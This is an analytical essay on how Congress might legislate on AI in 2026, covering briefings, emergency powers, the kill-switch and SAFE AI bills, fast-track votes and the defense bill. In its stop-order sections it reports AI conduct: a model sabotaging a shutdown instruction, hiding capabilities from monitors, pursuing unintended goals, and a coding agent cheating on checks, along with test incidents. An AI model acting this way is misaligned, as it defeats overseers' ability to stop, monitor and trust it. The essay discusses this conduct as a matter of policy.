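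Republicans criticized the session as strongly as Democrats did. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called it "just sort of dodge and punt", and Mike Rounds said, "They owe us a report, and we did not get the report." Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said Colby had refused to answer important yes-or-no questions and promised written replies instead, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon official's 'contemptuous' briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026). But Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, blamed the Democrats for treating Colby disrespectfully.

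That briefing concerned the military, and another official might have been more open about AI. But Colby was legally required to appear before a committee that oversees his department's budget, while Schumer was asking for a favor. Senators can retaliate. Raw Story's *Frustrated GOP senators sending Trump's Pentagon pointed message* (2026) reports that by 24 September, Republicans were holding up two Pentagon nominees to show their frustration with Colby. Such pressure can eventually get a better answer, but seldom in the few weeks before an election.

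Defense Daily reported that President Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks for information about their government work, and to work with the White House on their replies. The directive would cover AI companies with federal contracts, so it could complicate the House caucus's plan to hear from developers soon after an incident.

A willing administration can mislead senators too. Before the Senate voted in October 2002 to authorize war with Iraq, officials told senators in a classified briefing that Iraq could send drones carrying chemical or biological weapons against East Coast cities. Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, later said the claim had influenced his vote in favor. Investigators found no such capability after the invasion, and Air Force intelligence analysts had doubted the claim at the time. This is good evidence that secret information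 can move a vote, but also a strong reason to be wary of relying on it, because outside experts could not check the claim before the Senate acted.

An administration that wanted a law, as Obama's did in 2012, would show senators its most alarming material. The main risk for AI legislation in 2026 was that an administration opposed to a law could instead stress the voluntary testing already under way and China's progress. Senators could come away from such a briefing with a lopsided picture even if every statement in it was true.

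### Where a briefing does help

Briefings are most useful when members doubt that a threat is real or misunderstand it, and classified sessions seem to have helped with this before the 2024 vote to force the sale of TikTok. When Paul called for understanding AI before regulating it, his colleagues could have offered a briefing, which would have taken only an hour or two. It might not have persuaded Paul, but it would have made it harder for other senators to use the same argument.

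Four months after the incidents, Smalley's story on the new caucus still repeated the mistaken claim that Anthropic's models "broke out" of their test environments. The mistake matters for legislation because a model that defeats good containment calls for stronger safeguards on the model, while a badly configured test calls for rules about how companies run their tests. An independent engineer could explain this to senators in ten minutes without revealing any secrets.

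Most senators also had little direct experience of the technology. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the debate. Watching a current model find and exploit a flaw in a test network might teach a senator more than another speech about superintelligence. Unlike the New York simulation, which could only show what attackers might do one day, a live demonstration in 2026 would show what existing models can do.

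Secrecy is sometimes necessary. A regulator can't publish a working method for breaking into a water plant or making a pathogen more dangerous, but the people drafting a testing law need to know roughly how close current models are to such abilities. That affects which models the law should cover and how soon its requirements should take effect. Companies may also speak more openly about their security failures if competitors and attackers aren't listening. These are good reasons to brief the committee members and cleared aides who write the bill, before markup, when they can still change the details.

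A briefing can also lead to public evidence if senators insist on an unclassified summary. Schumer's first question would have been well suited to such a summary, because the administration could have released much of its testing framework without exposing secret test results. Outside experts could then have judged whether the tests were adequate, and senators could have quoted the summary in the debate over who should regulate.

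Democrats will be able to press harder once they control the Senate in January. Their committee chairs could summon officials to a closed session, hold a public hearing on whatever is safe to release, and then amend a bill based on both. Officials could still have as little to say as Colby did, but a chair with a committee majority could also subpoena the AI companies, which have the records of what their models did.

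## Emergency sessions and emergency powers

In September 2026, several members of Congress wanted the government to treat AI as an emergency, but they proposed different measures. Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session to give Congress more time. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted officials to be able to shut down a dangerous model without waiting for Congress. A president could also declare a national emergency and use powers that existing laws grant, or Congress could write rules in advance that guarantee a quick vote after a serious incident. Nobody prominent seems to have pushed either of these last two ideas that autumn, and only the shutdown power made it into a bill.

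### Recalling Congress

Article II of the Constitution lets the president convene one or both chambers "on extraordinary Occasions". Presidents have called both chambers back 27 times, most recently in 1948. The power mattered more when Congress was out of session for much of the year. Congress now meets year-round, and its leaders can call members back themselves.

The Speaker can call the House back from recess by announcing votes and giving members time to travel. Nancy Pelosi did this in the summer recess of August 2020 for a Saturday vote on a Postal Service bill. The bill passed 257 to 150, but the Republican Senate never took it up. The Senate's two party leaders can jointly call the Senate back earlier than scheduled.

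The 1948 session is the obvious precedent for an emergency session just before an election. On 15 July, in his speech accepting the Democratic nomination, President Harry Truman announced that he was calling the Republican-controlled Congress back on 26 July. He wanted it to act on inflation, housing, civil rights and other subjects, and pointed out that Republicans had promised some of the same things in their platform.

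Congress stayed in session for less than two weeks. It gave Truman controls on consumer credit and bank reserves to fight inflation, instead of the price controls he had asked for. It passed a housing law without the public housing he wanted, and approved a loan to build the United Nations headquarters. Southern Democrats filibustered a bill to abolish poll taxes until the Senate dropped it. Truman signed the inflation and housing laws but complained that they were inadequate. He campaigned against a "do-nothing" Congress that autumn and won the election.

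So the session did more for Truman's campaign than for his program. Even its small results depended on earlier work. The Senate had passed a broader housing bill that spring, so members had a text to cut down. In September 2026, the Senate's AI negotiators had no agreed text.

Donald Trump also had no reason to copy Truman. His own party ran both chambers, and Roll Call reported that he had called the AI warnings a "hoax". Only Trump or Mike Johnson could call Luna's special session, and both opposed new restrictions. Even a president who wanted a session could not make members vote on anything after making them assemble.

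### What the existing emergency laws allow

Trump responded to calls for legislation by saying the government did not need it. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he posted on 14 September. He was partly right, although the laws with "emergency" in their names are poorly suited to stopping an American AI developer.

A president can't order a private company to halt its software just because the danger is great. The power to do so must come from the Constitution or from a law Congress has passed, and the Constitution has no provision for such an order. In 1952, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no authority to do so.

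**The National Emergencies Act** of 1976 sets out how to declare an emergency. The president signs a declaration, names the laws whose powers he intends to use, and sends it to Congress. The declaration lasts a year and can be renewed indefinitely. It makes available more than 100 powers, which come from other laws rather than the act itself. Most of these powers concern things like military construction, public health and shipping. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025, partly because of the electricity that new technology would need, and that emergency helps AI companies build.

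**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** of 1977 is the broadest of those other laws, and presidents use it for most economic sanctions. To use it against an AI developer, a president would have to clear three hurdles:

1. He must declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A Chinese effort to steal a model might qualify. A model that an American company has lost control of in its own data center almost certainly would not.
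2. He may then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. This could cut off a developer's foreign customers or investors, but it is a weak basis for stopping an American company from training a model for Americans.
3. The order must avoid the act's exemption for "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok partly because of this exemption, and a chatbot's written answers would raise a similar argument.

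The courts have since become less willing to defer to presidents who use this act. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs, although it lets a president "regulate" imports. The case did not involve AI, but a president who used the act to license a whole domestic industry would be claiming an equally large power with less support in its wording.

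**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 applies to purely domestic companies, and most of it requires no declaration of emergency. It is mainly meant to get companies to produce things, and it lets the government require a company to accept government orders and fill them before any others. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude for military uses the company had ruled out, which is nearly the opposite of ordering a shutdown for safety.

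The act also lets the government allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to stop making a product, so the act nominally includes a power to halt production. But the rules allow allocation only for shortages that threaten national defense, and a dangerous model isn't a shortage. The government might argue that it needed the company's computing capacity for something else, but a judge would probably recognize that as a pretext.

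The act is more useful for getting information. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used it to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California later chose. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Critics said Congress had meant the act for surveys of defense industries. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. Because the reporting requirement rested on an executive order, a new president could end it, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

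Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to an off switch. It allows a president who has proclaimed a war or a threat of war to close facilities for wire communication. That might include a data center's connection to the internet, but no president has tried it. In 2020, Rand Paul introduced a bill to repeal the power, and he later blocked John Kennedy's kill switch bill.

### The power the government did use

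The government took two models offline in June 2026 without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

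Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that expressly rejected mandatory licensing or advance approval of models, as Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes. An administration that opposes regulation can evidently still act quickly against a particular model.

Export law is an awkward substitute for a shutdown power, though, because it controls who may access a technology. It would not stop a company's American staff from running a model internally, which is where OpenAI's breach began, and it would restrict a company less if the company could verify its users. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a company has limited ways to fight an order it thinks is mistaken.

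### Stop orders in the 2026 bills

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a detailed stop-order clause. The SAFE AI Act would also allow stop orders, under what *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls "targeted emergency authority". Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary of Commerce would hold that authority.

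| | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has already occurred, outside testing | A model poses "a serious and immediate danger" |
| Official | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| Duration | No end date | None given in the sponsors' announcement |
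| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | The announcement promises "due process", without details |

Lieu and Moran's bill lists four kinds of covered incident. The first is a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, and the second is a model hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system. The third is a model doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The fourth is loss of control, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

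The Secretary could act only after an incident, not on a test result showing that a model was about to become dangerous. Hiding from a monitor counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so this is less restrictive than it seems. The SAFE AI Act's trigger could apply before an incident, but officials and judges would have to decide how immediate a danger must be. Anthropic's draft bill also covered future risks but limited government action to those that were imminent and catastrophic. Critics complained that this let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

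The Kill Switch Act's trigger is both too narrow and too broad. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face breach began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this gap and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while one of the models in the breach was unreleased. The government could argue that the test no longer counted as one once the models reached another company's database, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good reply.

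Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which suggests that they wrote the exclusion before the incident became public. They evidently meant it to let companies provoke bad behavior in the laboratory without fear of a shutdown, which is sensible, and did not revise it after a laboratory test went wrong. An exception for tests that affect outsiders' systems would take a sentence or two.

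The definition of losing control, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that cheats to make its program pass a check, since nobody intended that goal. Developers often see mild behavior of this kind, so the Secretary could find a legal trigger for an order in most weeks. The main restraint would be the requirement that any action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

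The appeal process favors the government. A company's petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which could suspend the order while it considers the case. Meanwhile, defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The missing end date matters more for an AI model than for most products, because a newer model may replace it within months. A company could win in court a year later and find that nobody wants to buy the model it gets back. Congress set a better limit in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue an emergency order against a polluter without going to court first, but the order expires after 60 days unless the agency files a lawsuit. Either AI bill could include the same clause.

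### The case against emergency powers

Opponents' most serious worry is that a cabinet secretary who can shut down a company's main product might threaten to do so to punish the company for its politics or to help a competitor. The threat alone may be enough to make the company give in, and courts don't review threats. The risk is hard to dismiss when the president says, as Trump did, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

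Supporters of a new law can reply that the June export controls already gave the government much of this power, with less court review and no published trigger. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to tell Congress what prompted each order. This is a good argument for defining the power carefully. But the bill leaves the export controls in place, so an official who wanted to avoid its conditions could use those controls instead.

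Legal limits on emergency powers have also tended to fail. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has also needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Presidents have renewed the first emergency declared under the act, over Iran in 1979, for more than four decades.

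It is also unclear whether a shutdown would work as intended. Customers build hospital software and payment systems on these models, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised concerns about what would happen to businesses if a model were shut off. The Kill Switch Act partly anticipates this. An order could slow a model down or cut off particular users, and the bill asks the department to consider having customers move to a backup or an earlier version. But the department would have to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure only when it wrote the general rules, not when it issued an order, for which the bill relies on the word "proportionate".

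Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned blog post for corporate risk officers, reasonably asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure. A company can fairly easily stop serving a model from its own computers, but neither the company nor the government can switch off copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

When the bill came out, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, made the basic argument for it, which is that no law currently guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. The first half of Lieu's bill addresses this by requiring companies to keep that ability, and it is much easier to defend than the second half. Kennedy proposed roughly the same requirement.

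Still, officials need good information to use a stop order well. Lieu seems to accept this, since he is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The danger is that Congress approves the more dramatic stop-order power first and then feels it has dealt with the problem.

### Guaranteeing a vote in advance

One way to limit an emergency order is to make Congress vote on it by a deadline. Several laws already guarantee votes of this kind. The Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a federal agency's new rule, works like this in the Senate:

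1. The agency sends the rule to Congress, which starts the clock.
2. A member introduces a resolution of disapproval. The act prescribes its wording, so there is nothing to negotiate.
3. If the committee does nothing for 20 days, 30 senators can take the resolution away from it.
4. Opponents can't filibuster the motion to take it up. Debate lasts at most ten hours, and nobody can offer amendments.
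5. A simple majority passes it.

The procedure removes nearly every obstacle that stopped AI bills in September: the committee chair, the single objector and the 60-vote requirement. The president can still veto the result. Congress used the act successfully only once in its first 20 years, then cancelled 16 rules with it in 2017 and 2018, when one party held both chambers and the White House and wanted to undo the previous administration's work.

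Such a procedure suits a yes-or-no question about an existing document, such as an agency rule or a trade agreement, so it would suit a stop order well. Congress could provide that any order lapses after 30 days unless both chambers approve it, with a guaranteed vote in each. Paul sponsored a bill in 2024 that would have applied much the same rule to national emergencies in general, and a Senate committee approved it. For AI, the difficulty is that Congress may fail to act. A divided Congress could put a dangerous model back into service without meaning to if inaction ends the order, but the vote is hardly a limit if inaction continues it. The Clean Air Act avoids the problem by leaving the extension to a judge, who has to decide.

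Writing a whole AI safety law this way would be harder, because someone else would have to draft it. In the 1990s Congress let an independent commission choose which military bases to close, and its full list took effect unless Congress rejected it. Members accepted this because they agreed that some bases had to close and none wanted to be blamed for naming them. Members today don't agree on whether the Commerce Department should license AI models or whether federal law should override California's.

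If the clock started only when the president certified an AI emergency, a president who thought the danger was a hoax would never start it. A president would find it harder to block a trigger based on a confirmed incident above a set level of harm, or on a petition from 30 senators.

Even then, the House or Senate could set the guarantee aside, because the Constitution lets each chamber change its own rules at any time. The National Emergencies Act entitles members to a prompt vote on ending an emergency. In March 2025, House Republicans avoided voting on the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs by adopting a resolution declaring that, for this purpose, the remaining days of the year's session did not count as calendar days. They later extended the block, which lasted until February 2026, when a few Republicans joined Democrats to defeat another extension.

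A fast-track law would itself have to pass the Senate under the slower ordinary procedure, so it could not have helped in September. House Democrats could add a fast-track procedure to the House rules in January by a simple majority, but by then they will control the House floor and hardly need it. The procedure would help most in the Senate, but ending debate there on a change to the standing rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting, which is harder to get than the 60 votes an ordinary AI bill needs.

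## Attaching AI provisions to must-pass bills and using the lame-duck session

A sponsor who can't get floor time for an AI bill can try to add its text to a bill that will get floor time anyway. In early December 2026, the annual defense bill included limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Congress looked likely to pass them within days. Supporters of safety rules for AI developers had made much less progress. Their most promising measure, a clause letting companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, had been added to the defense bill earlier in the year but was dropped by mid-September.

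### Why sponsors attach measures to larger bills

Members vote on a large bill as a whole, so a senator who dislikes ten pages on AI has to decide whether they are bad enough to justify voting against the armed forces' programs, and usually they aren't. The president faces the same choice, because he can't veto part of a bill. In late 2025, Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, complained to Courier Newsroom that supporters of a ban on state AI laws "always look to attach it to something that they know will pass."

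The attached measure does not have to be closely related to the larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including a State Department bill, a water projects bill and the Fix Our Forests Act.

A sponsor who attaches a provision to a must-pass bill gives up control over it. A few committee and party leaders settle the final text in private, and they can drop the provision without a vote or an explanation. They also have good reason to drop anything that loses more votes for the larger bill than it adds. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the ban on state AI laws needed "a separate coalition", according to PYMNTS.

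### The three vehicles

**The defense authorization** sets policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, which makes it the most dependable vehicle. It usually moves in four steps:

1. The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes its own version, normally by early summer.
2. Members offer amendments. The House Rules Committee picks which ones get a vote. In the Senate, the managers of the bill gather the ones they have agreed on into a single "manager's amendment".
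3. The leaders of the two committees negotiate a common text.
4. Both chambers vote on that text, usually without further amendments.

Adding a provision on an outside subject to the defense bill requires the support of the Armed Services leaders and, by custom, the agreement of the "four corners," meaning the chair and senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. Representative Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, explained the custom in the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. For rules on AI developers, two of the four would be Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, who spent September 2026 disagreeing about those rules. Party leaders can override the custom, but they then have to defend the provision themselves.

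Congress could also attach AI provisions to **government funding bills**. It is supposed to pass 12 a year and often combines several into one bill, called an omnibus. The rules of both chambers restrict new policy in funding bills, but the House can waive its restriction in a special rule, and leaders often add unrelated legislation to an omnibus at the end. The 2022 requirement to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure became law as part of an omnibus.

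Relying on an omnibus is risky because Congress may not pass one. When the parties can't agree, they pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly extends existing spending and often contains little else. In fiscal year 2025, the armed forces spent a full year under a stopgap for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. That might happen again, since the committee's 2027 defense funding bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft awaiting markup on 15 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

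**Budget reconciliation** is a procedure for passing tax and spending bills. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to write the bill. The Senate then limits debate to 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster and a simple majority is enough to pass it. After the debate, senators can force votes on one amendment after another, in a session called a vote-a-rama.

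The Byrd rule keeps most other policy out of budget reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. The chair rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on its rules. A successful objection removes only that provision from the bill, unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

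| Vehicle | Support needed in the Senate | Main obstacle for an AI provision | A safety measure that could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization | 60 votes to end debate | Leaders of every committee concerned must agree | Security conditions on the models the Pentagon buys |
| Funding bills | 60 votes to end debate | Congress may pass only a short stopgap | Money for CAISI to test models |
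| Reconciliation | Simple majority | The Byrd rule | A data center tax break only for companies that accept outside audits |

The measures in the last column are weaker than the bills that members proposed in 2026. A developer could avoid some of them by not selling to the Pentagon or by giving up the tax break. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would still need a company's permission to test its models. A general duty to test, backed by fines, would probably fail the Byrd rule because the revenue from the fines would be incidental to the duty's purpose.

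### The ban on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill

Republicans used reconciliation in 2025 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main package of tax and spending cuts. In May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws regulating AI. The House passed the bill, including the ban, by 215 to 214 on 22 May.

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill because of it. Her one vote would have defeated the bill, so the ban passed the House partly because a supporter of the bill hadn't read it. This helps explain why sponsors like to put provisions in large bills and why their colleagues resent it.

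The Byrd rule was a problem for the House's ban in the Senate, because telling states not to enforce their AI laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported on 5 June that the Commerce Committee's text left the ban out. Cruz had replaced it with a funding condition. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* explains that a state that went on regulating AI would lose access to certain federal subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure.

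The parliamentarian accepted this approach but asked Cruz to narrow the wording. Cruz said only $500 million in new money was at stake, while Cantwell argued that states could still lose their shares of a $42 billion broadband program. The provision had passed the procedural test by then, but it still needed a majority, and some Republicans disliked it.

One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations. She and Cruz agreed on a version that would last five years and exempt some state laws, including those protecting children and performers. But even exempt laws could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The labor federation AFL-CIO said this made the new version more dangerous than the old one, because it could also block ordinary negligence and fraud claims. The Senate Commerce Committee published the federation's statement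 along with those of other critics.

Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the provision (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July, during a 27-hour vote-a-rama. It passed the bill 51 to 50 that day, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). The House agreed 218 to 214 on 3 July, and Trump signed the bill the next day.

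The 99 to 1 vote greatly overstates the opposition to the provision. Even Cruz voted to remove it, since it was going to lose anyway and he had nothing to gain by supporting it. A vote a day earlier on the five-year compromise might have been close. The margin on the whole bill is more informative. Republican leaders could lose only three of their own senators and still pass the bill, and they lost exactly three, so they could not risk defending an extra provision that divided their party.

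### The second attempt, December 2025

Supporters tried again that autumn to attach the ban to a bill, this time the defense bill. House Republican leaders wanted to add it, and the fight continued over the Thanksgiving recess (Everett, 2025, *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the push, which the defense committees in both chambers resisted (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 2 December Majority Leader John Thune said the two sides were "kind of dug in."

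The provision failed the four-corners test. Rogers, a Republican, told Politico he would oppose it because the relevant committees disagreed. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected to the policy itself as a giveaway to large technology companies. Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it and said leaders would look for another place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

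The final defense bill needed votes from both parties, so the ban was an even worse fit for it than for the budget bill, which Republicans could pass without Democratic votes. The Byrd rule didn't apply this time, and Sacks had the support of the president and the House leadership, but two committee leaders still wouldn't put their own bill at risk.

The same bill did include other AI provisions. MeriTalk reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, welcomed one meant to keep sensitive technology from being "supercharged" in rival countries with American help. The Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen in the enacted law. One creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks. Another requires the department to develop a standard way of assessing the models it already uses. These provisions govern the Pentagon's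 own conduct, so the Armed Services committees could write them without asking Cruz or Cantwell.

### An AI law that got through: the National AI Initiative Act

The most important AI law passed as part of a defense bill so far is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021. It set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and authorized more than $6 billion over five years, mostly for the National Science Foundation. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for companies to manage AI risks.

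Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the House Science Committee, introduced the National AI Initiative Act together in March 2020. The bill was therefore written by two of the "four corners", the senior Democrat and Republican on the responsible committee in each chamber. Senators from both parties had proposed something similar in 2019, and Trump had signed an executive order that year with many of the same research aims.

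Hardly anyone had a reason to fight the act, because it gave money and tasks to agencies that wanted them, imposed no duties on companies, and overrode no state laws. It also had a modest safety benefit. When the government later wanted an office to test frontier models, it put one in the standards institute, which by then had staff working on AI risk.

Even the defense bill was at risk that year. Trump vetoed it on 23 December 2020, partly because Congress had refused to attach a repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on 28 December, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on 1 January 2021. The bill therefore became law with a low-profile research act in it but without the disputed repeal Trump had wanted.

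### The antitrust exemption in the 2026 defense bill

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Two AI companies that agreed to delay a model because they both thought it was dangerous could therefore face a lawsuit. In 2026, members of both parties tried to remove this risk through the defense bill.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted the House version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 18 June. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed the Senate version on 13 July, and that day's Congressional Record lists it first among 108 proposed amendments to the defense bill. Ten days later they also introduced it as a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

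The separate bill would let companies share information and help one another with specified risks, including AI-assisted weapons, theft of models by China, and models that escape human oversight or improve themselves dangerously. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of a model to reduce those risks, if they first told the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and how far the restriction would go.

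A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action served another purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the risks overall.

The sponsors presented the measure mainly as a defense against Chinese spying, which suited a defense bill. Theft by a hostile country was fifth on the list of risks in the July amendment and first in the separate bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, quotes supporters ranging from Google and the conservative Heritage Foundation to the safety group Encode AI. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said companies that could legally coordinate would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats.

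There are reasonable objections. The bill says explicitly that it doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but that statement covers only the sharing of information. It doesn't cover agreements to delay models, where companies would be more tempted to protect their profits. The department would also have to keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might never learn that several laboratories had found a danger serious enough to stop work.

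The exemption would have removed a legal obstacle to the kind of pacing that employees of AI companies had asked the government to support in July, though it would not have made anyone slow down either. It would have cost no money and needed no regulator. Of the 2026 safety proposals, it most resembled the measures that get into defense bills.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a place in the bill for a narrow exemption earlier in the year but had since lost it. Antitrust law belongs to the Judiciary committees, so the sponsors needed agreement from a different set of committee leaders. The Trump administration was also hostile to a much broader exemption that AI companies wanted so they could coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported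 that the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Early reports on the December text covered the chip controls and did not mention an exemption.

### The chip controls, July to December 2026

The chip controls followed the same route with more success. They began as three separate bills, and Senator Jim Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item from 15 July, describes them:

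- The **AI Overwatch Act** would give Congress a role in decisions about exporting AI chips to countries such as China. It would also ban sales of the most advanced ones for a time, and the Senate's managers had cut that period from two years to 18 months.
- The **MATCH Act** would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- The **Chip Security Act** would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder.

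By then, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with bipartisan support, and Banks and Warren were leading the effort in the Senate. The managers planned to include all three in their amendment. On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defense bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost.

The House passed its own version on 22 July. The full Senate seems never to have passed one, since the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the December text as a product of the House bill and the version the committee had approved on 16 June. The 108 amendments from 13 July therefore had little chance of a floor vote. Their sponsors had to persuade the negotiators instead, which favored measures that already had powerful backers among them.

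The chip bills had such backers. House and Senate leaders agreed to include them, and on 3 December they got the last approval they needed, from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. The ban would cover chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The government was still allowing the previous generation into China case by case.

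Much of the technology industry opposed all three bills. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column by a former Republican congressman, argued that they would harm American chip companies and that the defense bill should pass without them. The leaders included them anyway, so industry opposition alone can't explain why AI safety rules failed that year. The chip bills hurt some of the richest companies in the world, but both parties already wanted to be tougher on China, and the relevant committee leaders could agree on how.

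Both chambers published texts on 8 December. Some differences remained between them, according to the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House text included the three chip bills, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

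The bill's other AI provisions mostly concern the military's own use of AI. The Institute for Law & AI found that the committees' summer versions dealt with AI purchasing and autonomous weapons. The House text also has a pilot program for tools that automatically check the security of data in AI systems. The negotiated texts were public and the final votes were close, so it was too late in practice to add rules for AI developers.

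### The lame-duck session of 2024

Supporters of AI bills had already hoped to pass them in a lame-duck session two years earlier. Their main aim was to make the government's AI testing office, then called the AI Safety Institute, permanent by law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to do so in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved another in September. In October, more than 60 companies and organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass such a bill before the end of the year.

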